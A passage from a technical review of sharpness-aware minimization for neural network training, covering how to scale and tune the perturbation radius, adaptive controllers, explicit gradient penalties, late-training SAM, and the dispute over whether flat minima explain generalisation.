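Haas and colleagues prove that no other power of n does better. If ρ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the output blows up, and if it shrinks faster, SAM turns into SGD. In a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, SAM with the 1/√n scaling behaved almost exactly like SAM applied to the last layer alone, even at moderate widths. The first of SAM's two backward passes could therefore stop after the last layer, which would bring the computation close to that of SGD but might reduce accuracy.

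The remedy, µP², multiplies each layer's gradient by its own factor before the uphill step, in the ratio n : 1 : 1/n for the input, hidden and output layers. µP uses the same ratio for step sizes. With µP², the best pair (η, ρ) for the three-layer network stayed the same at widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. With a single radius scaled as 1/√n, SAM barely improved on SGD, and the best ρ varied at random. With µP², the best ρ also carried over between vision transformers of width 192, 384 and 768 trained on ImageNet.

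The accuracy gain from µP² itself can be tiny. For a wide ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with every setting tuned, µP² reached 97.23 per cent against 97.19 for the single radius. µP² is useful because the search can be done on a small network. The theory assumes a fixed training time and batch size, and does not cover depth. Haas and colleagues also found that networks with ordinary initialisation sometimes keep the same best η and ρ across widths after long training, which the infinite-width theory rules out. The constant 0.2 for the three largest networks of Shin and colleagues may be an example of this.

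### Radii that follow the scale of the weights

A fixed radius also means different things for weights of different sizes. *ASAM* (2021) replaces the ball around the parameters with a region that stretches with them, so that large weights may move further than small ones. The constraint becomes ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ, where T is diagonal. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) describes two versions: the elementwise one uses the absolute value of each weight, plus a small constant, and the layerwise one uses the norm of the weight's whole layer. The uphill step is

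ε = ρT²∇L / ‖T∇L‖

On the two-parameter loss ½(uv − 1)², ASAM's elementwise step changes u and v by the same percentage if we ignore its small constant, so the worst loss in its region is the same at every minimum. With ρ = 0.05, this loss is 0.0026 at both (1, 1) and (4, 1/4), whereas SAM's worst loss is about eight times as high at the second point as at the first. ASAM therefore does not explicitly favour any of these minima. It still drifts because the step size is finite, but near the balanced point this drift is η times SAM's, or a tenth of it at η = 0.1.

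That is the intended behaviour in one sense, since all these minima compute the same function. In a real network, minima also differ in what they compute, so ASAM can still favour some over others, and *ASAM* reports better test accuracy than SAM. But the example conflicts with Deng and Pang's argument that ASAM favours flatter minima because its uphill step is effectively longer than SAM's within the same stretched region.

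Scale-aware radii still need tuning. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Sharpness-Aware Minimization by Learning Perturbation Radius*, found that SAM and ASAM were both sensitive to ρ on a paraphrase-detection task with the language model DeBERTa, and that the best ρ differed between them. In the analysis of Haas and colleagues, only the elementwise version, of the variants they compare, perturbs every layer without layer-by-layer factors, but its single ρ must still grow as √n under µP.

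### A study of 900 networks

The largest experiment on how ρ interacts with the other settings is Deng and Pang's CIFAR-100 study from August 2026. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19 for 200 epochs, at batch sizes from 32 to 512 and step sizes from 0.01 to 0.2. The 900 runs took as much compute as 1,800 ordinary ones because each step required two gradients.

For each combination of network, batch size and step size, they computed the rank correlation between ρ and the largest Hessian eigenvalue over the 18 radii. It ranged from −0.68 to −0.99 for the ResNet and from −0.30 to −0.99 for the VGG. The −0.30, at η = 0.01 and b = 256, is the only one of the 50 values that chance could easily explain, and they attribute it to one faulty eigenvalue estimate. So within this range of settings, a larger radius reliably gives a lower λ_max. However, they measured λ_max at the epoch with the best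 test accuracy, so the networks they compare had not all trained for the same number of epochs.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports the reverse at a much smaller step size. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.001, b = 256 and six radii from 0.0025 to 0.5, larger radii gave sharper minima by the paper's measures, often with a smaller gap between training and test performance. That step size is a tenth of the smallest in the 900-network study. Agarwala and Dauphin also found that SAM failed to lower the top eigenvalues when η was small, so the step size may explain the conflict, but nobody has tested this by varying η alone.

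### What the bound can and cannot tell a practitioner

Deng and Pang offer their bound, λ_max ≤ (bΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3), as guidance for choosing ρ. Its origin shows how far to trust it. Near a perfect fit with squared error, the loss is ½wᵀHw, measuring w from the minimum. Under their assumptions about gradient noise, one SAM step makes the expected loss at least

(η²/b) · [Tr(H²) + 2ρTr(H³)/‖∇L‖ + ρ²Tr(H⁴)/‖∇L‖²]

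times what it was. A minimum is stable only if this factor is at most 1. All three terms are positive, so each of them alone must also be at most 1, and the middle one gives the published bound.

Keeping only the middle term makes the bound empty as ρ goes to zero, since it then allows any sharpness at all. The first term does not involve ρ and would have prevented this. Keeping all three gives a tighter condition from the same assumptions:

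λ_max(1 + ρλ_max/‖∇L‖) ≤ √b/η

The table compares the two with the full-batch limit of Long and Bartlett from the previous section, for b = 128, η = 0.1 and a gradient norm of 1.

| Radius ρ | Published bound | All three terms | Full-batch SAM limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 29 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 86 | 67 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 186 | 103 | 19.6 |
| 0 | No limit | 113 | 20 |

At this batch size the full-batch limit is the strictest at every radius, so the published bound would rarely constrain training. Shin and colleagues' stability analysis of unnormalised SAM avoids the problem at ρ = 0, because its condition λ_max(1 + ρλ_max) ≤ 2/η reduces to the ordinary limit λ_max ≤ 2/η. The analysis also includes separate conditions on how much the Hessian varies between examples.

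The claim that a larger ρ forces flatter minima also assumes that Γ, the bound on the gradient norm, stays fixed as ρ changes. But when SAM bounces steadily across a one-parameter valley, the gradient norm is ηρλ²/(2 − ηλ), which is proportional to ρ. Substituting this for Γ cancels ρ from the bound and leaves a condition that every such bounce satisfies for any batch size of 2 or more. Mini-batch training doesn't settle into such a regular bounce, but the gradient norm is still a result of training rather than a constant.

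The accuracy results are even harder to reconcile with the advice. Settings with a looser bound gave higher peak test accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.905 for the ResNet and 0.907 for the VGG over 279 distinct values of (b/(2ρη²))^(1/3).

The most likely explanation is that much of the grid lies beyond the best settings. Deng and Pang's plots show accuracy falling when the radius becomes too large, and a step size of 0.2 with a batch of 32 is aggressive on its own. The formula squares the step size η, so η contributes a 400-fold variation, compared with 16-fold for the batch size. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect η. Deng and Pang acknowledge that the correlation describes the three settings together, not the effect of any one. The result means that the lowest achievable λ_max is a bad target in practice, and the bound does not show how far to lower it.

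### Schedules and controllers for the radius

Chen and Zhou argue that no fixed radius can suit a whole training run, because the loss surface around the parameters keeps changing. The simplest response is to schedule ρ. *Make Sharpness-Aware Minimization Stronger* (2022) proves that a variant of SAM converges when η and ρ both shrink as 1/√t, where t is the step number, and the initial ρ is at most a constant times the initial η. This ties ρ to η, but it also makes the regularisation fade during training. For small steps, SAM's drift towards lower λ_max is proportional to ηρ², which falls as t^(−3/2) under this schedule. Summed over infinitely many steps, this drift coefficient is only 2.6 times its value at the first step. With ρ constant and the same schedule for η, the sum would grow without limit.

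Convergence proofs therefore favour a radius that shrinks, while the methods that adapt ρ to the loss tend to enlarge it late in training, when gradients are small. The controller of Deng and Pang, TLC-SAM, belongs to the latter group. Its comparison of the actual and the predicted rise in loss is almost free, because both numbers are by-products of SAM's two gradients. Every K steps the controller takes the ratio r of the prediction's smoothed relative error to its previous value and multiplies ρ by

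exp(−log r / (1 + |log r|))

If the error halves, the radius ρ grows by a factor of 1.5, and if the error doubles, ρ shrinks by a third. The radius always stays between its starting value and a chosen maximum.

The gains over a fixed radius are small. The largest across three networks and two datasets was 0.53 points, for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where SAM had gained 1.2 points over SGD. The other five differences ranged from −0.01 to 0.21 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Adding the controller to Eigen-SAM raised test accuracy from 78.10 to 78.52 per cent and lowered λ_max from 460 to 428.

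The controller also doesn't remove the need for tuning. It reacts to changes in the error and has no target level, so the starting radius still matters, and it adds a warm-up length, an update interval, a smoothing factor and a maximum radius. Near a minimum, the error can also stop depending on the radius. On the quadratic ½λx², the relative error is ρ/(2|x|), but once SAM bounces steadily across the minimum, |x| is proportional to ρ. The error is then (2 − ηλ)/(2ηλ), so the controller cannot use it to detect that ρ is too large.

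*Learning from Loss Landscape* (2025) uses sharpness-aware training to choose the numerical precision of each layer. It reports that training converged faster with an adaptive radius than with fixed ones on three image networks, without losing accuracy. In the same experiments, accuracy fell steeply when the radius ρ was too large.

Held-out data gives a more direct signal. LETS, a method by Wang and colleagues, learns ρ during training. After each SAM step, it computes the loss on a training batch and a validation batch, then updates ρ by gradient descent on half the squared difference between the two losses. The exact gradient involves the Hessian, which LETS replaces with a diagonal matrix of squared gradients. Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than SAM on image and language tasks.

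LETS computes four gradients per step, twice as many as SAM, but it needs one run instead of a grid search over ρ. It also needs a validation set throughout training and a step size for ρ. Its objective is the squared gap between training and validation loss. This gap can be small for a network that fits the training data badly, so a ρ large enough to prevent fitting could score well. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that the squared gap worked best of the three objectives they tried, which included the validation loss itself.

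### Changing something other than the radius

Weighted SAM, which Yue and colleagues proposed in 2023, separates the strength of SAM's gradient penalty from the length of its uphill step. It mixes the gradients before and after that step:

(1 − ω)∇L(w) + ω∇L(w + ρĝ)

Here ĝ is again the gradient scaled to length one. To first order the penalty is ωρ‖∇L‖, and ω = 1 gives SAM. This means choosing ω as well as ρ. Chen and Zhou tested a similar method on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100, and searched 17 values for a fixed mixing weight. The best value beat SAM, but their own method, which re-estimates the mixture during training, did better.

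*Improving Generalization and Convergence by Enhancing Implicit Regularization* (2024) introduces IRE, a method that strengthens the implicit bias instead. Drift along the manifold of minima is slow, and a larger η would speed it up but make the steep directions unstable. IRE therefore multiplies the update by 1 + κ in flat directions only. To find them, it estimates the diagonal of the Gauss–Newton part from one extra gradient every ten steps, and treats the fraction γ of parameters with the smallest entries as flat. IRE requires about 1.1 gradient computations per step on average.

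IRE improved the test accuracy of SGD, AdamW and SAM in all the image experiments, and it halved the time AdamW needed to pretrain language models of 60 to 229 million parameters. But the experiments used a grid search to tune κ and γ, with κ at 1 or 2 for convolutional networks and at 20 or 50 for vision transformers. They also used IRE only after the training loss had fallen to about 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the experiment.

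Choosing flat directions parameter by parameter is also an approximation, because it leaves the steep directions undisturbed only when they line up with individual parameters. At the minimum (2, ½) of the two-parameter loss, the diagonal of the Hessian is (¼, 4), so IRE would enlarge the steps in u. The curvature that determines stability would then be (1 + κ)/4 + 4. With κ = 50, it rises from 4.25 to 16.75, and the largest stable η falls from 0.47 to 0.12.

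A practitioner could also drop ρ and control flatness through η. At the edge of stability, full-batch gradient descent holds λ_max at about 2/η, so a target sharpness S corresponds to η = 2/S. Measuring λ_max every hundred steps, as in Eigen-SAM, takes little compute. However, setting η this way also fixes the speed of training, and with small batches λ_max settles below 2/η by an amount that no formula predicts reliably. If the practitioner instead measured λ_max and kept η safely below 2/λ_max, η would no longer limit sharpness, and progressive sharpening could continue as it does under gradient flow.

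The table gives the total compute for each search, in units of one SGD run, using the grids above and five step sizes. η comes from the SGD runs in every search except the joint one.

| Method | Further settings searched | Gradients per step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | None | 1 | 5 |
| SAM, default ρ | None | 2 | 7 |
| LETS | None | 4 | 9 |
| IRE | 6 pairs of κ and γ | 1.1 | 11.6 |
| SAM, ρ tuned after η | 6 radii | 2 | 17 |
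| SAM, joint search | 30 pairs of η and ρ | 2 | 60 |
| Weighted SAM | 6 radii × 17 weights | 2 | 209 |

The entry for LETS optimistically assumes that its own settings need no tuning. Searching on a smaller network makes the largest difference. A vision transformer of width 192 needs roughly a sixteenth of the computation of one of width 768. If the best settings carry over as they do under µP², doing the joint search for SAM at the smaller width and then training once at full width reduces the total computation from 60 to about 6. The same approach reduces SGD's total from 5 to about 1.3, so SAM still needs more than four times as much computation to tune and train.

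## Experiments that replace implicit with explicit regularisation, and whether flatness is the reason

Explicit regularisation takes more computation than SGD, so it is worth using only if it can replace the implicit kind or add something to it. To test whether it can replace the implicit kind, several groups weakened SGD's implicit penalty by using smaller steps or larger batches, then added an explicit penalty to the loss.

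### Adding the implicit penalty by hand

Barrett and Dherin began with the two-parameter network, using a target of 0.6 instead of 1. They added (γ/2)‖∇L‖² to the loss and took steps so small that the implicit penalty almost vanished. They started from (2.8, 3.5) with γ = 0.5, which makes the explicit penalty equal to the implicit penalty of gradient descent at η = 1, a step size at which gradient descent would diverge. The table gives the sharpness of the minimum where each run ends. For this target the flattest minimum has sharpness 1.2.

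| Start (u, v) | Tiny steps | Moderate steps | Tiny steps with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.8, 3.5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| (75, 74.925) | 11.3 | 9.7 | 1.8 |

The explicit penalty leads to flatter solutions than the moderate steps do. Its effect is largest from the distant start because it acts only while the fit is poor, and uv begins there at about 5,600 instead of 9.8.

Barrett and Dherin then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the penalty added explicitly and gained more than 12 points of test accuracy. They meant this as a control, because their claim that the implicit penalty helps would have been in doubt if the explicit one had not helped. Such a large gain suggests that the network without the penalty was poorly tuned, so the result is little evidence of how the method compares with well-tuned SGD.

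Smith and colleagues matched SGD more closely by penalising the mean squared norm of the mini-batch gradients, the quantity in their modified loss. They trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a step size too small for good test accuracy and tried different penalty strengths. The penalty raised test accuracy, and the best strength was the one that corresponds in theory to a step size of 2⁻⁶, which was also the best step size for ordinary SGD. This supports both the form of the penalty and its coefficient, η/4.

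### Training without mini-batches

Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed the sampling noise by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the full batch. They then added changes one after another until it matched SGD.

| Training | Parameter updates | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128, 300 epochs | 117,000 | 95.7 |
| Full batch, 300 epochs | 300 | 75.4 |
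| Full batch, 3,000 epochs | 3,000 | 87.4 |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.9 |
| The same, with a gradient penalty | 3,000 | 95.4 |
| The same, with the penalty on groups of 32 | 3,000 | 95.7 |

Clipping shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold. Longer training and clipping closed about 18 points of the 20-point gap between full-batch training and SGD, and the penalty closed most of the rest. The penalty might have closed more of the gap if it had been added first.

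The penalty applied to the gradients of separate groups of examples rather than to the full-batch gradient, so it included the variation between groups that SGD's implicit penalty contains. The experiment shows that random sampling is unnecessary for good test accuracy, but the final runs needed ten times as many epochs as the SGD baseline and a second gradient at each step, or about twenty times the gradient computation.

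### Which penalties close the gap between batch sizes

Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, compared four penalties side by side. They trained a ResNet-18 on four image datasets with batches of 128 and of 5,120, then repeated the large-batch training with each penalty. They split every large batch into 40 micro-batches of 128 examples and penalised the average squared norm of one of these vectors, computed on each micro-batch:

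- **Gradient norm:** the ordinary loss gradient.
- **Fisher trace:** the loss gradient with labels drawn from the network's own predictions.
- **Average Jacobian:** the gradient of the network's outputs, with equal weight on every class.
- **Unit Jacobian:** the gradient of the outputs, with random weights on the classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
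| SGD, batch 128 | 92.3 | 71.0 | 39.6 | 93.7 |
| SGD, batch 5,120 | 90.0 | 66.5 | 27.7 | 90.4 |
| With gradient norm | 92.0 | 70.2 | 37.8 | 92.8 |
| With Fisher trace | 91.8 | 71.2 | 40.3 | 93.7 |
| With average Jacobian | 90.4 | 66.0 | 22.9 | 91.8 |
| With unit Jacobian | 90.5 | 66.4 | 26.1 | 92.1 |

The gradient-norm penalty closed between 72 and 85 per cent of the gap on every dataset. The Fisher penalty closed all of it on three datasets and 77 per cent on CIFAR-10. The Jacobian penalties did best on SVHN, where they closed at most half of the gap, and they made the results worse on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

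The Fisher penalty is the most directly related to curvature. With sampled labels, each example's expected gradient is zero, so the expected penalty on a micro-batch is the Gauss–Newton trace divided by the number of examples in it. The Jacobian penalties also measure how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, but they don't account for how confident the network is about each example and class. That information comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and Novack and colleagues suggest that the Jacobian penalties fall short because they leave it out.

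They tuned the step size and the penalty strength separately for each kind of training. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't test whether the best penalty strength is the η/4 of the small-batch run. The benefit also disappeared when they made the micro-batches nearly as large as the batch. The theory predicts this for the gradient norm, because the variance between micro-batches then drops out of the penalty.

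Gradient grafting takes the direction of each step from one training method and the length from another. When Novack and colleagues combined large-batch directions with small-batch lengths, they recovered the accuracy of small batches on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, so such findings may not hold across datasets. They also note that all their experiments use images, so language tasks and transformers remain untested.

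These studies show that a gradient penalty can provide much of the regularisation that comes from small batches or large steps. They are weaker evidence that flatness is the reason, because each study evaluated its penalties mainly by test accuracy, and a gradient penalty changes the whole training path as well as the final curvature.

### Whether SAM adds to SGD

SAM usually runs with the same step size and batch size as SGD, so its effect comes on top of SGD's implicit regularisation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, asked when during training that effect arises. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD, switched to SAM at a chosen epoch, and kept the total number of epochs fixed. Runs that differed only in the switching epoch shared their starting weights and mini-batch order, so they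 were identical until one of them switched.

Using SAM for only the last few epochs gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout training. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the last one to five of 200 epochs were enough. The sharpness λ_max also fell to about the level that full SAM training reaches. The result held for ASAM and for SAM without normalisation. For small vision transformers that began training with Adam, it held for test accuracy.

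Zhou and colleagues found that the opposite order, SAM first and then SGD, did much less. A substantial gap to full SAM remained even when SAM ran for the first 80 per cent of training. Changing the radius ρ of the early SAM phase between 0.02 and 0.2 made no significant difference to the final test error. When SAM ran to the end, larger radii in this range gave better results.

A full-batch experiment shows why using SAM early in training has little lasting effect. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, SAM kept the sharpness well below the limit of 200. After a switch to gradient descent, progressive sharpening quickly raised the sharpness to 200, where it oscillated, no matter how late the switch came.

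So SAM has an effect that SGD with the same settings does not, but the effect lasts only while SAM is running. SAM can therefore be used only at the end of training, which takes less computation. Five epochs of SAM after 195 of SGD need 2.5 per cent more gradient computation than SGD alone, compared with 100 per cent more for SAM throughout. Tuning would also take less computation, since six radii could be tried from one SGD checkpoint. In the units of the previous section, this would raise the computation for a search over five step sizes from 5 to 5.3, instead of to 17. That assumes the best radius for a short final phase is also a good one overall, which these experiments did not check.

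Zhou and colleagues removed the last cut in the step size from their schedules to make runs with different switching points comparable, which limits how far the result applies. Many practical schedules lower η almost to zero, so SAM would have to act in its final epochs with very small steps.

### Why a few epochs are enough

Zhou and colleagues explain the speed by instability. Their theory treats the network as linear in its parameters near a minimum with zero loss and uses SAM without normalisation. It also assumes that gradient noise is stronger in directions of higher curvature, with a constant κ that measures how well the two line up. For SGD, every stable minimum then satisfies

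‖H‖_F² ≤ b/(κη²)

where ‖H‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian. For SAM the condition is

‖H‖_F² (1 + (κρ²/b)‖H‖_F²) ≤ b/(κη²)

The extra factor makes SAM's condition stricter. Dividing both sides by b/(κη²) shows that the difference depends only on the ratio ρ/η. The largest stable Frobenius norm is 21 per cent lower than for SGD if ρ equals η, and about five times lower if ρ is 25 times η. Zhou and colleagues used ρ = 0.1 for SAM without normalisation, and their WideResNet schedule lowered η from 0.1 to 0.004 by epoch 120. This raises the ratio from 1 to 25, so in theory SAM should differ most from SGD late in training.

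Earlier experiments indicate that SGD tends to settle close to its own stability limit. Such a minimum violates SAM's stability condition, so when training switches to SAM, small deviations from the minimum grow exponentially and the parameters leave it. Zhou and colleagues argue that the parameters stay in the same valley because the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic far from the minimum. The valley walls are therefore less curved higher up, where SAM becomes stable again, and the parameters then descend to a flatter minimum.

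The two-parameter loss ½(uv − 1)² behaves this way. With η = 0.2, gradient descent is stable at the minimum (3, 1/3), whose sharpness is 9.11. Unnormalised SAM with ρ = 0.05 multiplies a small error there by −1.65 at each step. When SAM starts at uv = 1.01, the loss climbs to about 1.4 after eleven steps and then falls sharply. After about fifteen steps, SAM has reached a minimum with sharpness 4.6. Gradient descent would stay at this new minimum because the two-parameter loss lacks the progressive sharpening that pushes sharpness back up in a neural network.

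Measurements on real networks are consistent with this account. After the switch from SGD to SAM, the training loss first rose exponentially and then declined. Zhou and colleagues found no loss barrier along the straight line between the SGD and SAM solutions, and the curvature increased towards the SGD solution.

Instability also explains the speed better than drift along the manifold of minima does. In the theory of Wen and colleagues, the drift takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, which is 100,000 at η = 0.004 and ρ = 0.05. One to five epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 take about 400 to 2,000 steps.

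The proofs only partly support this explanation. The theorem behind the claim that SAM stays in its valley covers only a single parameter and full-batch training. The theorem on fast convergence guarantees that the expected loss shrinks from any starting point, so it cannot hold for the same loss and settings under which SAM escapes from a minimum. It could at best describe the flatter region that SAM reaches afterwards. It also requires ρ to be at most η/24, and at that ratio SAM's stability condition is less than 0.1 per cent stricter than SGD's.

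### The argument that flatness is the cause

SAM lowers sharpness and raises test accuracy, and many take this as evidence that the first causes the second. The argument needs four premises:

1. The method ends at flatter minima than the method it replaces.
2. The measured flatness is a property of the function that the network computes, and not of how its weights happen to be scaled.
3. Among the networks that training produces, the flatter ones do better on new data.
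4. Flatness itself brings the improvement, and not something else that changes with it.

For SAM the first premise has good support, including Zhou's switching experiments and Deng and Pang's 900 networks. The other three are in dispute.

### Rescaling, and measures that ignore it

Dinh and colleagues' objection concerns the scale of the weights. Multiplying the input of a rectified linear unit by α > 0 multiplies its output by α. Multiplying all the weights entering a layer by α and dividing all the weights leaving it by α therefore gives exactly the same function, but the second derivatives with respect to the outgoing weights are multiplied by α².

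On the two-parameter loss, this rescaling moves the balanced minimum (1, 1) to (α, 1/α), where the sharpness is α² + 1/α², or about 10,000 at α = 100. For networks with rectified linear units, any good minimum has equally good copies that are arbitrarily sharp, so low sharpness cannot be necessary for good generalisation.

One reply is to use a measure of flatness that rescaling does not change. Multiplying each second derivative by the square of its parameter and adding the results gives u²·v² + v²·u² on the two-parameter loss, which is 2 at every minimum. ASAM's stretched region follows the same idea.

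Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, take a different route. They compute the Hessian of a single layer's weights, divide its eigenvalues λᵢ by their sum, and treat the results pᵢ as probabilities. Their measure is the negative of the Rényi entropy,

(1/(1 − α)) log Σᵢ pᵢ^α

where α is now the order of the entropy, a number the user chooses. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which cancels. The entropy is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the measure penalises uneven curvature. With α = 2, a layer with eigenvalues 10 and 1 has an entropy of 0.18, and one with eigenvalues 6 and 5 has 0.68, close to the maximum for two eigenvalues. Zhang, Sun and Liu report strong and consistent correlations with generalisation, and say that a version of SAM based on the measure clearly beats ordinary SAM.

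Because of this cancellation, a layer with eigenvalues 100 and 10 gets the same score as one with 10 and 1, although the loss rises ten times as fast in the first. The measure reflects the shape of the curvature but not its size, so it differs from flatness as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described it.

Another possible reply is that training does not place networks at random along the curves of equivalent weights. Networks with similar initialisations and training settings may have similar scales, so raw sharpness could still rank them correctly, but this needs to be tested.

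Sharpness measures that are invariant to rescaling are also less directly connected to the optimiser. The stability limit 2/η applies to the raw λ_max, and SAM takes an uphill step of fixed length in the raw weights. Even if an invariant measure predicted test accuracy perfectly, we would still need to explain why large steps and SAM lower it, since they act on a different quantity.

### Whether flatter networks do better in practice

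An early large study, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2019), compared many candidate measures and found that those based on flatness correlated better with generalisation than weight norms did.

Later work on larger models and newer settings weakened that result. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of ASAM's sharpness measure, which is unaffected by rescaling. They trained networks from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, fine-tuned the image-and-text model CLIP on ImageNet, and fine-tuned the language model BERT on a sentence-comparison task. Sharpness did not correlate well with test performance. It correlated instead with training settings such as the step size, which helped in some set-ups and hurt in others. In several cases the sharper networks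 did better on data that differed from the training distribution. In one respect this matters more than Dinh's objection, because people actually train these networks and the measure already allows for rescaling.

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) found that SAM lowered λ_max, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, at every batch size they tried, but its gain in test accuracy vanished at larger batch sizes. Very strong dropout also lowered λ_max but made test accuracy worse. Batch normalisation improved accuracy without consistently lowering λ_max.

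Such mixed results could arise if the step size changes both the sharpness and some other property that matters for accuracy. The correlation between sharpness and accuracy would then depend on which of the two has the larger effect on accuracy. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, identify the norm of the weights as one such property. They trained fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks with full-batch gradient descent from small initial weights, always to the same training loss.

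Below a critical step size, the final sharpness and norm barely depended on the step size η. The critical value was about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches on the way to that training loss. Above it, the sharpness fell in proportion to 1/η and the norm rose. On 5,000 MNIST digits with squared error, the test loss was lowest at an intermediate step size. This pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and absent on CIFAR-10 with squared error. The smallest steps gave the solutions with the smallest norm, which were never the best.

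Their solvable model shows how an intermediate value can be best. The network has one weight wᵢ per input entry, outputs Σ wᵢ²xᵢ, and is trained on a single example. For example, the input could be (1, 2) and the target 3, as given by the rule "add the two entries". If q is the part of the output that comes from the first entry, then w₁² = q and w₂² = (3 − q)/2. Every q between 0 and 3 fits the example exactly.

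- The squared norm of the weights is (3 + q)/2, which is smallest at q = 0.
- The sharpness is 4(6 − q), which is smallest at q = 3.
- The expected squared error on new inputs with independent standard normal entries is 1.25(q − 1)², which is smallest at q = 1.

Suppose that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest norm that the limit 2/η allows. With a step size below 0.083, the limit has no effect and the error is 1.25. At η = 0.1 the limit is 20, which forces q up to 1, and the network learns the correct rule. At η = 0.125 the limit is 16, q is 2, and the error returns to 1.25. The solution with the smallest norm overall and the flattest solution are both wrong, with errors of 1.25 and 5.

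Matveev and colleagues used only full-batch training and mostly small networks. The model also depends on the data, and in a classification variant they analyse, the flattest solution generalises better than the one with the smallest norm.

### Flat minima that generalise badly

The strongest evidence against the fourth premise comes from cases where flat minima fail to generalise. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness to Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks, using the Hessian trace to measure sharpness. They found three situations, depending on the architecture and the data. In the first, every flattest model provably generalises. In the second, some flattest models fail to generalise, and so do algorithms that minimise sharpness. In the third, some flattest models fail to generalise, but SAM and similar algorithms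 still generalise well.

A short calculation shows how a flattest model can be useless. Let each input consist of d entries, each +1 or −1, and let the label be the product of the first two. The hidden units have bias terms, and the loss is half the squared error. At zero loss, the trace of the Hessian is the average squared norm of the output's gradient with respect to the parameters. An active hidden unit with activation s and output weight a contributes s² + a²(d + 1) to this squared norm, which is at least 2√(d + 1)·|a·s|. The products a·s must add up to a label of ±1, so the trace is at least 2√(d + 1).

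Two very different networks reach this lower bound:

- **A memorising network** has one hidden unit for each training example, active only on that example. It outputs zero on every input that it has not seen.
- **A network that has learned the rule** has four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two entries. It is correct on every input.

With d = 30 and 100 distinct training examples, the memorising network and the network that has learned the rule both have a trace of 11.1, so the trace does not distinguish them. Choosing the network with the lower sharpness λ_max would wrongly select the memorising one. Its λ_max is 0.11, because each example bends the loss in a separate direction. The network that has learned the rule has a λ_max of at least 1.4 if the examples divide evenly among the four units, because many examples then share a direction.

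If such flattest models exist and SAM still does not converge to them, something besides low sharpness must help determine which solution it reaches. The evidence that SAM generalises in this situation comes from experiments, not a proof.

Schliserman and colleagues also prove that flatness can fail to ensure good generalisation on simpler problems, giving smooth convex examples where a flat minimum generalises badly and a sharp one generalises well. They define a flat minimum very strictly, as a point around which the training loss is zero everywhere within a given distance. Even flatness this strict on the training set does not rule out bad generalisation, because the loss on new examples can be steep in directions that the training examples do not constrain.

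The algorithms can fail too. Gradient descent on SAM's original objective, which uses the exact worst point in the ball, converges to a flat minimum that can generalise badly. SAM itself can converge to a sharp minimum. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD generalise optimally in the same setting. The upper bounds for both sharpness-aware methods have an extra term of order η²ρ²T, where T is the number of steps. At η = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and the 117,000 steps of Geiping's SGD baseline, η²ρ²T is about 3, too large for the bound to guarantee anything if the hidden constants are near 1. These failures occur in worst cases built for a proof. They refute the claim that flatness is sufficient for good generalisation, but give little evidence of how often it fails in image classification.

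*Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (Sun and Lin, 2026) proves that SAM generalises well in wide networks with one hidden layer, provided that some weights close to the initial ones fit the data. With n training examples and about n steps, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. However, the full-batch theorem requires the radius ρ to be at most 1/(ηT²). For T = 50,000 steps and a learning rate of η = 0.1, that is 4 × 10⁻⁹, about ten million times smaller than the usual 0.05. SAM with such a small radius is practically gradient descent, so the theorem is not evidence that flatness explains the generalisation.

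### SAM can change which features a network uses

SAM may improve accuracy through effects that sharpness does not measure. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) compared SAM with gradient descent on linear networks in which each input feature has its own weight in every layer. They used the logistic loss on linearly separable data, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges.

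With one layer, SAM and gradient descent end in the same direction. With two, they can differ even on a single training example. Take a variant of SAM that moves every weight uphill by the same amount ρ, and suppose that a feature of size m has the same positive weight w in both layers. The uphill step shrinks the weight to w − ρ, so apart from a factor common to all features,

dw/dt = m(w − ρ)

A weight that starts above ρ grows, and one that starts below ρ shrinks to zero. With ρ = 1, a weight that starts at 1.5 on a feature of size 1 grows, while a weight that starts at 0.5 on a feature of size 2 shrinks to zero. Gradient descent from the same point would end up relying on the larger feature.

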